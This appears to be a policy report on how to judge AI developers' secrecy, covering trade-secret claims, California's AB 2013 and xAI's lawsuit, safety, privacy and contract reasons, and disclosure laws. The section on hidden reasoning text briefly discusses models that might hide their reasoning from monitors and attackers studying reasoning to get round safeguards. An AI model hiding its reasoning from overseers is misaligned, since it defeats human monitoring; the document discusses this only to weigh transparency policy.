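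Unraveling also depends on everyone agreeing which results are better. A high score on a hacking test may impress a security company and alarm a regulator. Some withheld facts can't be ranked. Four trillion tokens of training data isn't plainly better or worse than twelve trillion, so a developer that withholds the number isn't necessarily hiding bad news.

Many of a developer's most important claims are hard to verify. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which patients can't check because "best" is too vague. "We take safety seriously" is also too vague to check. Careful and careless developers can both publish that sentence, and a careful developer that leaves it out isn't hiding anything.

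Outside reviewers can make some claims verifiable, but only if the public learns something about the review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI (2026)* notes that developers may be more willing to host reviewers who publish nothing, but that outsiders then can't judge the review's scope, quality or conclusions. Grossman suggests using a warranty when a quality is too costly to verify. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can easily see whether it breaks down, so a seller who won't guarantee against breakdowns invites suspicion. An AI developer that can't prove its training data is lawful could still promise to pay its customers' damages if they lose a copyright case. Refusing to make that promise might reveal more than silence about the data.

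Companies also disclose bad news more often than these models predict. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour or may fear lawsuits over late disclosure. The basic models leave out reputation because they treat each disclosure as a single transaction.

### Reading a particular silence

Silence is strong evidence of an unwelcome answer when the company almost certainly knows the answer, could credibly give a good one with little harm to itself, and has declined a direct question. For example, OpenAI refused to tell the 2025 index which products had supplied user data for o3. OpenAI must have known, and answering "none", as IBM did for Granite, would have revealed little to a rival. A reader could reasonably have inferred that OpenAI's answer was not "none", and OpenAI's general description of its training data supports this because it includes data from users. A reader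 could not have inferred from the silence which products were involved or how much data they supplied.

A developer's refusal to publish the exact proportions of its training data is weak evidence of anything bad. Rivals could use the figures, outsiders would struggle to check them, and no particular mixture is obviously the right one.

Timing can strengthen or weaken the inference. Zhu notes that the cost of disclosing commercial information may fall over time, which lowers the threshold for disclosing it. A developer that still refuses to describe a model it retired two years ago needs a better reason than it did at launch. A short delay is harder to interpret, because the company may be protecting a temporary advantage or waiting for good news to publish alongside the bad.

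Readers learn little from a refusal if the company has always refused that kind of question. If it used to answer and then stopped, as several developers did between the 2024 and 2025 indexes, something has probably changed, though that could be its competitors or its lawyers' advice. Companies know that readers make this comparison. Jin and colleagues cite a model in which a firm withholds even good news, because disclosing it now would make a later silence harder to explain. Readers who criticise a developer more harshly for dropping a figure than for never publishing one give other developers a reason not to publish such figures at all.

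## Testing a trade-secret claim

When Anthropic declined to answer 27 questions in the 2025 transparency index, it said each time that the information was proprietary. That claim has to be tested item by item, because some of the information may be a valuable secret and some may not. The legal definition of a trade secret suits this task because it applies to one piece of information at a time. If an item doesn't meet the definition, the developer may still be free to withhold it, but it needs a different reason.

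### Four questions from the legal definition

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a brief in the company's lawsuit against California, summarises the state's rule. Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because it is unknown and its owner has tried to keep it secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has nearly the same definition, but also excludes information that others could readily work out by legitimate means. Courts expect the owner to say what the secret is, too. PPC Land (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, requires enough detail to separate the secret from general knowledge in the field. For any item a developer withholds, a reader can therefore ask:

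1. Is it unknown to rivals?
2. Does its value come from being secret?
3. Has the developer guarded it?
4. Can the developer identify it specifically?

Rivals know that every large developer trains on web pages, so that fact isn't a secret, but a developer's particular selection of pages might be. xAI cites a court decision that a novel combination of public information can qualify as a trade secret, and argues that rivals would value its balance of public and non-public sources, and of text, images and audio. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own proprietary information. A developer doesn't have to own a book for its choice to train on that book to be a trade secret, though the choice would still need to be worth something to a rival.

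An unusual data source easily passes the test of value, because competitors who learned of it could get the same data. Dataset size is a harder case. xAI argues that rivals who knew the size of its datasets could find gaps in their own training, but they couldn't learn what was missing from a single total. The five developers in the 2025 index that published their totals evidently didn't think rivals would gain much from them.

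Most developers can show that they guard their data. xAI says it has employees sign confidentiality agreements, limits access by role and time, and simulates security breaches. These precautions are sensible, but xAI's confidentiality policy covers every part of the development process, so it doesn't help an outsider tell a valuable secret from a trivial one. Asking whether a developer has kept information secret is more useful for catching facts it has already disclosed. In 2024, for example, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power, so it could not now call that a secret.

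xAI also points out that judges in other AI cases have issued protective orders covering training data. Those orders show that the data may be sensitive. They are weaker evidence that any particular fact is a trade secret, because a judge can issue one to let the two sides exchange documents without first deciding the status of each fact.

Broad claims are most likely to fail for lack of specificity. "Our training data" could mean almost anything. The developer can instead describe the secret as "the score below which we discard a web page", which identifies one number without publishing it.

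### When forced disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court decided that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to register its pesticides, and it challenged a law that let the agency use and disclose the data. The Court decided that whether the Fifth Amendment protected the data depended on when Monsanto had submitted it.

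- **Before October 1972:** the pesticide law did not promise confidentiality, so disclosure would not be a taking.
- **October 1972 to September 1978:** the law let Monsanto mark data as a trade secret and promised to protect it, so disclosure could be a taking.
- **From October 1978:** Monsanto knew that the agency could disclose the data and submitted it anyway to get its products registered, so disclosure would not be a taking.

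Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, concludes that a taking depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality under the laws in force when it developed the information. A developer that builds a model after a disclosure law has passed therefore has a weaker claim than one that finished its model earlier.

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients in descending order of quantity. xAI quotes the court as saying that a state destroying valuable trade secrets must show "more than a possible beneficial effect". The decision does not bind courts in California. An ordered list of ingredients is close to a recipe, so the case better supports protecting the proportions of a training mixture than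 protecting a general description of sources.

### California's twelve topics

Assembly Bill 2013, California's training data law, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the training datasets for each generative AI system they have released to Californians since the start of 2022. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes a court order listing the 12 topics the summary must cover. For each topic, the table below gives an invented general answer, followed by the kind of detail a rival might be able to use.

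| Topic | A general answer | Detail a rival might use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Public websites and licensed archives | The name of an archive that no rival uses |
| 2. How the data serves the system's purpose | It improves answers about science | The developer's ranking of its datasets by usefulness |
| 3. Number of data points, in ranges | 10 to 20 trillion tokens | The exact size of each dataset |
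| 4. Types of data points | Text, images and code | A detailed breakdown by subject |
| 5. Whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material | Yes | Little, unless the answer lists works |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Some of it | Suppliers and prices |
| 7. Whether it includes personal information | Yes | Little |
| 8. Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | No | Little |
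| 9. Cleaning and processing, and their purpose | Removed duplicates and spam | The filters and their settings |
| 10. When the developer collected the data | 2019 to the present | Little, unless the answer gives dates for each source |
| 11. When the developer first used the data | 2023 | How long each stage of development took |
| 12. Whether it used synthetic data | Yes | How it generated and checked the data |

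Developers can address all 12 topics in general terms that would give a rival very little. But AB 2013 doesn't define "high-level", as Crowell's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes, and has no provisions for protecting trade secrets. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety, does let developers redact trade secrets. California also provides no form for the AB 2013 disclosure, while the EU has a template for its own training data summary.

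The bill's history suggests that legislators wanted to let developers keep some secrets. An earlier version required a "description of each dataset". According to the law firm ECJ, legislators changed this to a summary in recognition that a developer's selection of datasets might itself be proprietary. ECJ also doubts that a single summary of all the data would satisfy the law's purpose, and asks whether a developer could comply with a list of sources that doesn't match each dataset to its supplier.

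The law sets no penalties of its own. Popular AI reports that California would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law and that the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, and posted a limited disclosure the next day. xAI describes this disclosure as a precaution and says that it reveals no trade secrets. By its own account, then, a summary can be general enough to be safe. Its objection is that California might find this one inadequate and demand more.

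xAI also comes close to conceding several topics altogether. It argues that the questions about intellectual property, personal information, consumer information and cleaning would expose trade secrets if they demanded more than a "yes" or "no". This implies that a bare yes or no would be harmless. It makes no specific argument that the dates of collection or first use are secret.

xAI's argument about sources is better. xAI gives the example of legal data, which many developers might take from the courts' own websites. A developer that also used Justia, a legal information website, or the Government Publishing Office might get material that the others lacked, and a rival who saw those names could collect it too. According to Popular AI, xAI argued in its reply brief on appeal that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. That is plausible if the account names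 the sources, but a general description such as "public legal websites" would reveal far less than the name "Justia".

xAI argues in two ways that the law takes its property without compensation. First, it says California takes a trade secret outright by publishing it, because the owner's right to keep others out is central to that kind of property. Second, it says the law goes too far as a regulation, which courts judge by weighing the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

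xAI's expectations look more reasonable for its older models. It started developing models in early 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill, and it released Grok-1 and Grok-2 before the governor signed the law in September 2024. Grok-3 followed in February 2025 and Grok-4 in July 2025, when xAI knew that a disclosure duty was coming. It may have gathered much of the data for those models earlier, though. Its expectations also rest on general trade-secret law, and it has pointed to no specific promise of confidentiality like the one in the pesticide law. xAI could answer that Monsanto received a government registration in return for its data, while California gives AI developers nothing comparable.

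### The March 2026 ruling

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against the company while the case continued. To get one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win. Bernal did accept that xAI had the right to sue, because it faced a credible threat of enforcement. The company had disclosed only part of what the law might require, and the state had declined to rule out enforcing it.

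The trade-secret claim failed at this stage because xAI had described it too generally. According to PPC Land, xAI did not allege in its complaint that it used unique datasets, that its datasets were meaningfully larger or smaller than competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. It acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap and argued that the differences matter, but did not say how its own datasets differed. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of "generalizations and hypotheticals". The legal-data example has the same weakness, because xAI described what some developers might do.

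If a developer says that its data is a trade secret, a reader can ask whether it at least claims that the data, the amount or the method differs from what its rivals use. The developer could answer without naming its sources.

The ruling doesn't establish that xAI has no trade secrets. Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, quote Bernal's remark that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets", and point out that the challenges may still succeed. A trade-secret case can also be decided on grounds other than secrecy. xAI separately sued OpenAI, alleging that it had obtained xAI's secrets through former employees. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a judge dismissed the suit because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information. The dismissal therefore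 doesn't show whether the information was secret. xAI has appealed, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

#### Free speech

xAI also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. US courts are much more tolerant of some laws of this kind than others. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that a law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it. For commercial speech, courts usually apply a milder test from a case called *Central Hudson*. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

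Bernal thought AB 2013 probably concerns commercial speech, because it gives people information about products they might use. In The Volokh Conspiracy's extracts, he gives the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical or scientific data before relying on it. xAI argued that the law targeted its models' political slant, since the law's supporters hoped to expose data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal replied that this phrase came from a labour federation's arguments for the bill, and that nothing in the law's text regulates a model's output.

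xAI said that consumers care how well a model performs and would learn nothing useful from its data. Bernal wrote that this "strains credulity". He was less sure that the law goes no further than it needs to, and thought that later evidence might show that high-level summaries are of limited use. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its free speech claim, but not a likelihood.

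The argument about consumers is relevant to free speech, and also to takings, where courts may weigh the public benefit. It doesn't help establish that something is a trade secret, because a fact can be useless to both consumers and rivals, or valuable to both.

#### Vagueness

A law can also be unconstitutional if people can't tell what it requires. xAI complained that AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and that a summary could be 100 words or 100 pages. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, xAI also asked whether a developer could name "the Internet" as its source or would have to specify the Library of Congress.

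Bernal was not persuaded, because xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint and the law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list of topics. He left some questions for later, including whether the law covers all the data used in development or only the data used in training.

It is still fair to ask whether "the Internet" would be a detailed enough answer, because that decides how much xAI has to reveal. But if nobody knows how much detail the law requires, xAI will struggle to prove its trade-secret claim, because it has to show that the law requires it to disclose a secret.

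### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in March. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, quotes its description of Bernal's ruling as "flawed from top to bottom". MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes Bonta's answer that the disclosures are "classic commercial speech". California's lawyers also said that xAI had still not identified a specific trade secret that it would have to publish. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported California. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises its brief, which argues for a relaxed First Amendment test when a law requires accurate information about a commercial product.

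The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. That question is difficult for California because the law sets the 12 topics as a minimum, with no upper limit on what a summary must include.

By 28 November the court had not published a decision. Bernal has paused the original case in the meantime, and developers still have to post their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so even a win for California would leave the constitutional claims unresolved. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad win for xAI on free speech could threaten transparency rules in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

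### The summaries developers have posted

OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries without suing. Sokhansanj considers both summaries general, especially OpenAI's, and thinks they would substantially weaken xAI's claim if California treats them as adequate. The company would then have to show that the same kind of summary would harm xAI in a way that it doesn't harm competitors.

Like OpenAI's summary, xAI's describes its data sources in broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. According to Popular AI, OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018. OpenAI's groups cover its systems as a whole, so readers can't tell from them how one model's data differed from another's.

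These summaries are good evidence that a developer can describe its data in outline without serious harm, but much weaker evidence that xAI could safely name its sources, because OpenAI hasn't named its own. If California accepts summaries this general, xAI's secrets are probably safe, but the public won't learn much from the law.

### Strong and weak claims

The exact rules a developer uses to filter training data are among the strongest candidates for trade-secret protection, because a rival that had them could skip the trial and error behind them. They are hard to infer from a finished model, and the developer can easily identify them as a specific secret. The claim covers the rules and their settings, but not the fact that the developer filters its data. IBM disclosed eight cleaning steps for Granite, along with their methods, so a developer that refuses to name even one kind of filter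 needs a better explanation than trade secrecy.

The claim is similarly strong for the final mixture of training data, because rivals could copy the proportions and developers rarely publish them. A harmless-looking figure might also reveal a secret here. Suppose a developer reports 8 trillion tokens of web pages, 1 trillion of books and 1 trillion of code. A rival can work out that the collection is 80% web pages. The real mixture could be quite different, since the developer may have repeated the books several times during training and used only some of the web pages, but the rival would still have a useful starting point. The developer could avoid this by giving only a total or a wide range, which AB 2013 appears to allow.

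Whether a data supplier's identity is a trade secret depends on the supplier and on what is already public. The name of a small archive that no other developer uses could be a valuable secret. Once a supplier has announced a deal in a press release, its identity is no longer secret. If a well-known supplier's deal is unannounced, the price may be more sensitive than the name.

A developer has a weak trade-secret claim over whether it used copyrighted works at all. Copyright covers most books and much of the web, so rivals already assume that a large model learned from copyrighted material, and confirming it would tell them almost nothing. Copyright holders would be more interested, and silence might save the developer from a lawsuit, but avoiding a lawsuit is different from gaining an advantage over competitors, which is the kind of value xAI itself relies on. The claim is stronger for more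 detailed questions, because a full list of works would also show which ones the developer chose.

xAI complains that AB 2013 covers models that consumers no longer regularly use, but secrecy claims about old models are usually weaker, unless the developer is still using the same data in newer ones.

xAI's best reply is that answers can be harmless separately and revealing together. A rival could compare the summaries for two successive models and see that the developer had added a large amount of video, started using synthetic data and changed suppliers, all shortly before its scores improved. OpenAI's willingness to publish an outline doesn't disprove this, because xAI may depend more on unusual data. xAI says that its models have topped performance benchmarks even though it started later than many competitors, and it credits its datasets for part of that success.

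This argument supports keeping summaries general and letting a developer withhold a particular name or figure, but it's a poor reason to refuse a yes-or-no answer about copyright or personal information. Courts can use measures such as sealing to protect secrets, which answers any objection from xAI that identifying its secrets would destroy them. Even in public, xAI could have alleged that it uses sources its main rivals don't, which would have revealed very little to them.

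## Testing claims based on safety, privacy and contracts

A reader can check a trade-secret claim against a legal definition. A warning that publication would be dangerous is harder to test, and outsiders hesitate to challenge it because if they are wrong, people could get hurt. It helps to start from the strongest version of the developer's reason, ask for the evidence that should support it, and look for a way to protect the same people with less secrecy.

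| Reason | Strongest form | Evidence to ask for | Narrower measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The missing detail gives an attacker something they can't easily get elsewhere | Who could use it, for what, and how much is already public | Remove the dangerous passage and show it to an independent expert |
| Privacy | Publication would expose people who never agreed to it | What personal information the material contains, and whether outsiders could identify anyone | Totals, de-identified extracts or supervised access |
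| Contracts | Another party relied on the developer's promise of secrecy | What the clause covers, who asked for it, and whether the developer sought consent to disclose | Publish whatever the clause doesn't cover |
| Legal privilege | Companies need to speak frankly to their lawyers | That the document asked for or gave legal advice | Publish the underlying facts, which privilege doesn't protect |

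### GPT-2 and the fear of misuse

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the full version because it feared misuse. It released a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the process, explains that the gaps gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

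In August, OpenAI said that four outside research organisations were also studying the model, including the unreleased full version. It published a reusable legal agreement for sharing models. It also said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version released in August, could change its plan to release the full version.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. But a Cornell survey found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the August version (6.91 out of 10, against 6.72), which made OpenAI more willing to release it. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.

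The lack of observed misuse doesn't show whether the delay was necessary. OpenAI may have overestimated the danger, the delay may have prevented misuse, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding the original was protecting the public less. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

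The staged release was still a good way to keep a secret in many respects. OpenAI named the danger, let outsiders study the withheld model and finished the release within nine months. However, OpenAI chose those outsiders itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access, partly because testers might fear losing it if they shared unflattering results.

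### The GPT-4 report and combined reasons

OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) identifies the model as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data, then refined with human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". It didn't say which reason applied to which item.

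When a developer cites both competition and safety as reasons for secrecy, the reasons are hard to test because the developer can fall back on one when somebody challenges the other. A reader can separate them by asking, for each withheld item, what a rival could learn from it and then what an attacker could learn.

| Item | Value to a rival | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Moderate: helps in estimating costs and design choices | Very little |
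| Hardware and computing power | Moderate: indicates budget and efficiency | Very little |
| Dataset construction | High: sources, filters and proportions | Some: named websites are targets for planted material |
| Training method | High | Some: details of the safety training might help someone undo it |

These rough judgments suggest that competition explains why OpenAI withheld most of the items on the list, and that concern about misuse explains withholding only particular details in the last two rows. Publishing the model's size, for example, would not have helped anyone write malware.

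OpenAI could argue more broadly that withholding technical details is safer because they help more companies build powerful models quickly and perhaps carelessly. This would be a reason to withhold size and computing power, but it is also very convenient for developers, because anything useful to a rival would count as dangerous. A developer that relies on this argument should at least publish facts that wouldn't help anyone build a model, such as whether the training data included copyrighted books.

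The two reasons also call for different remedies. A competitive reason weakens as a model ages, so a developer that gives one should disclose the information after a delay. If an item is dangerous, an independent expert can confirm that without publishing it. OpenAI promised to give further technical details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh secrecy against scientific value. Its public disclosure changed little, and two years later Stanford CRFM gave it a score of 0 on disclosing how it acquired o3's data.

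### Tests for biological and chemical risks

The case for secrecy is much stronger for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A difficult question published with its correct answer could serve as instructions. But readers need to know how hard the test was before they can trust a developer's claim that the model is safe.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard meant to satisfy both needs. It has 28 criteria, and a report can meet each one fully, partly or not at all. The researchers consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies, and changed or dropped criteria that the experts thought might expose sensitive information.

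| What STREAM asks developers to publish | What it specifically lets them hold back |
|---|---|
| The kind of attacker and the ability that the test concerns | |
| Which scores would indicate danger or rule it out, and whether the developer chose them beforehand | |
| An example question and answer, and whether it is typical | Major parts, if enough remains to show how complex the task is |
| The number of questions and the scoring method | |
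| The qualifications and number of any human graders | Details likely to identify them |
| The model version, its active safeguards and any attempts to get round them | Methods that would help attackers, if at least one third party has seen them |
| How the testers drew out the model's best performance | Sensitive details, if a third party vouches for the rigour of the work |
| Scores, their uncertainty and a human or other comparison | |
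| The conclusion, what would disprove it, and notable disagreements | |

Under the standard, developers may also withhold other hazardous details if they state in their report that they gave the specific information to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party provides a statement about it. This condition makes the standard useful for judging secrecy claims. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with such bodies. Getting a statement should add little work for them.

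McCaslin and colleagues use an invented question about modifying a pathogen to show how much information can remain after redaction. They black out the pathogen, the trait and the laboratory steps. Readers can still see that the question requires a complete protocol, roughly how many words are missing from the answer, and that the question is about average in difficulty for the test.

Many omissions from real reports have nothing to do with hazards. For o3, OpenAI changed a published test of laboratory protocols from multiple choice to open-ended questions, which made it harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues point out that outsiders can't follow such changes unless the developer documents them well. Publishing those changes, the number of questions or the margin of error wouldn't help anybody make a weapon.

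A developer might reply that publishing even a score is hazardous, because attackers could use high scores to choose a model. In that case, it could publish only whether the model crossed the danger threshold and have an outside body confirm the score. STREAM covers only how tests are reported, so a developer can meet every criterion with a badly designed test.

### Hidden reasoning text

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers read this reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, for signs of deception, and programmers use it to find where an answer went wrong. OpenAI hid the text when it released its o1 model in September 2024 and showed users a summary instead.

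OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three considerations behind the decision not to show users the model's raw reasoning: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring that reasoning. OpenAI thought that if it trained a model to keep its reasoning polite and within policy, the reasoning might no longer reveal what the model was really doing. It therefore wanted to avoid such training, and it didn't want to show users the uncensored result.

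The monitoring argument is a good reason not to train the reasoning text, a weaker reason to hide it, and no reason to hide it from safety researchers. User experience justifies hiding the text by default, but a programmer who wants to read it could switch it on. The remaining reason is competition, since rivals can train their own models on another model's reasoning, a practice called distillation. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to be what OpenAI meant by competitive advantage, and complained as a developer about paying for text he couldn't see.

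Anthropic at first chose instead to show users the raw reasoning of its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) explained that reading this reasoning would help users check answers and had already helped researchers spot deception. The company planned to encrypt only passages with potentially harmful content, on subjects such as weapons. It warned that attackers might study the reasoning to find ways round the model's safeguards and, much more speculatively, that models might learn to hide their thoughts if they expected people to read them.

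Anthropic later switched to showing summaries instead of the full reasoning for its Claude 4 models, and told customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team. Google also replaced the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro with summaries in 2025. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product manager quoted by VentureBeat, called the change "purely cosmetic" but accepted that developers had real uses for the raw text. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, told VentureBeat that hiding it makes copying harder. His "cynical explanation" for OpenAI's original decision was that people would have noticed how incoherent the text was.

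By late 2026 Anthropic had become stricter still. According to *Thinking*, its guide for programmers, no setting returns the raw text of a model's reasoning, and the newest models return a summary only if the customer asks for one. The guide's stated reason for summaries, "preventing misuse", is vague. OpenAI also offers only summaries, according to its *Reasoning models*. Both companies charge customers for the hidden text.

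Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that distillers use thousands of fake accounts, and that a model trained on Claude's reasoning can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic has also accused a rival, Moonshot, of trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. The accusation rests on Anthropic's own analysis of its traffic, but it supports secrecy much better than a general reference to competition does.

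Distillation needs a great deal of text, so the risk of copying is a good reason not to give every customer the raw reasoning, but a weak reason not to publish a few transcripts. With *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic released a long transcript of Claude's chain of thought from the discovery of a new attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to the reasoning of internal models in 2026. Fear of copying is therefore a poor reason for a developer to withhold the relevant reasoning after an incident, though the transcript might contain private information or an attack that still works.

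### Secrecy with an end date

Security researchers use coordinated vulnerability disclosure to handle information that is dangerous for a limited time. Whoever finds a flaw first tells only the people who can fix it, gives them time to respond, and then publishes. The secrecy protects users of the flawed product and ends when the flaw is fixed or on an agreed date.

Anthropic followed this practice in 2026 after its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with a company researcher, found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes verify that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, and Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as experimental. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected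 work needed to recover a key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. On 28 July it published a full paper with demonstration code and coordinated an announcement to the public mailing list of NIST, the US standards agency. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the designers then withdrew HAWK from consideration. The secrecy lasted less than two months and clearly benefited the designers, who could examine the attack before everyone else saw it.

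HAWK was an easy case because nobody was using it, so Anthropic could safely publish everything. Anthropic acknowledges that how researchers should respond if a model breaks a system in everyday use is still an open question. The discovery was also good publicity for Claude. A developer has much less incentive to publish a flaw in its own model, and no outsider who found the flaw is waiting to announce it.

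The same questions apply when a developer keeps quiet about a flaw in its own system: who the silence protects, what the developer is doing in the meantime, and what will end the silence. A developer answers the last question if it says it will wait until customers have installed the update, but not if it only cites "security reasons". Some weaknesses in AI models may never be completely fixed. In that case, the developer can set a date to review its decision to withhold details, and meanwhile publish how often an attack succeeds without publishing the attack.

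### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, families and employers, so a developer has a good reason not to publish their conversations. But privacy doesn't justify withholding how many conversations the developer used in training, which products they came from or whether users could opt out, because those facts wouldn't identify anyone.

If outsiders need the conversations themselves, a developer can de-identify them by removing details such as names and addresses. This may fail when the remaining details, such as a rare illness in a small town, point to one person. Restricted access lets a few people study more of the original material under rules against copying or publishing it, but the public then has to rely on what those people report. The two measures work well together. In the copyright litigation over ChatGPT, for example, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over de-identified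 user logs under a protective order. A developer that refuses outright should be able to explain why neither measure would work.

For staff and contractors, a description is often enough. A reader who knows a grader's qualifications, as STREAM requires, doesn't need the grader's name.

A privacy claim also depends on whose privacy is at stake. Anthropic gives privacy as one reason why some models' encrypted reasoning works only for the account that created it or for linked accounts. The restriction protects a customer whose transcript leaks, but that protection doesn't explain why customers can't read the reasoning from their own conversations.

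### Contracts

A developer that breaks a confidentiality clause could face a lawsuit and lose a supplier. But a contract may cover less than the developer implies. IBM's contract with Webhose, for example, kept the payment secret, but IBM could still name Webhose as a supplier. If a developer says a contract prevents it from answering, a reader can ask whether the clause covers the price, the supplier's name or the existence of the deal.

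It matters just as much who asked for the clause. A data supplier may insist on secrecy to protect its negotiations with other customers. If the developer asked for it, the contract only reflects the developer's own preference, and the developer can usually waive a clause that exists for its benefit. Contracts with evaluators often work this way. For example, an agreement prevented Epoch AI for a time from revealing that OpenAI had funded its FrontierMath test. For METR's 2026 risk report, the four participating companies likewise had to approve publication of their non-public evidence, so none of them could fairly cite that arrangement as a reason METR had to keep something secret.

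If the clause does protect somebody else, the developer can ask for permission to disclose. For example, it can ask a supplier in a single email whether it may publish the supplier's name, and a refusal would be evidence that the developer is not free to disclose it. A developer that cites a contract without saying whether it asked gives readers little reason to believe that the contract is the obstacle.

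## Checking what the law requires and what it lets developers redact

A developer with a believable reason for withholding something may still have a legal duty to disclose it. That depends mostly on its size, whether it has released the model, and the kind of information withheld. The developer may have to publish the information, give it to a regulator that keeps it confidential, or not disclose it at all. The table shows the main rules for a large American developer as of December 2026, including a New York law that takes effect in January 2027 and a set of voluntary commitments.

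| Regime | Information covered | Recipient | Deadline | Permitted redactions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: published documents | Safety framework; transparency report on each new frontier model | The public | Framework changes within 30 days; report by the day of release | Only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law | Up to $1 million per violation |
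| SB 53: confidential reports | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, the appropriate authority | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger. Internal use: every three months or another reasonable schedule | None stated | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety framework, transparency reports, safety incidents | The public; New York State for incidents | 72 hours for incidents | Check the final Act and the new state office's rules | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
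| EU AI Act: training data summary | Outline of the data used to train a general-purpose model | The public | When the model goes on sale; August 2027 for models from before August 2025 | The template asks only for an outline | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act: documentation and incidents | How the developer built and tested the model; serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Documentation on request; incidents "without undue delay" | None stated, but officials must protect trade secrets | Same as above |
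| White House Accord (voluntary) | Internal controls and audits | Outside auditors and a committee of the board | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | No rules announced | None |
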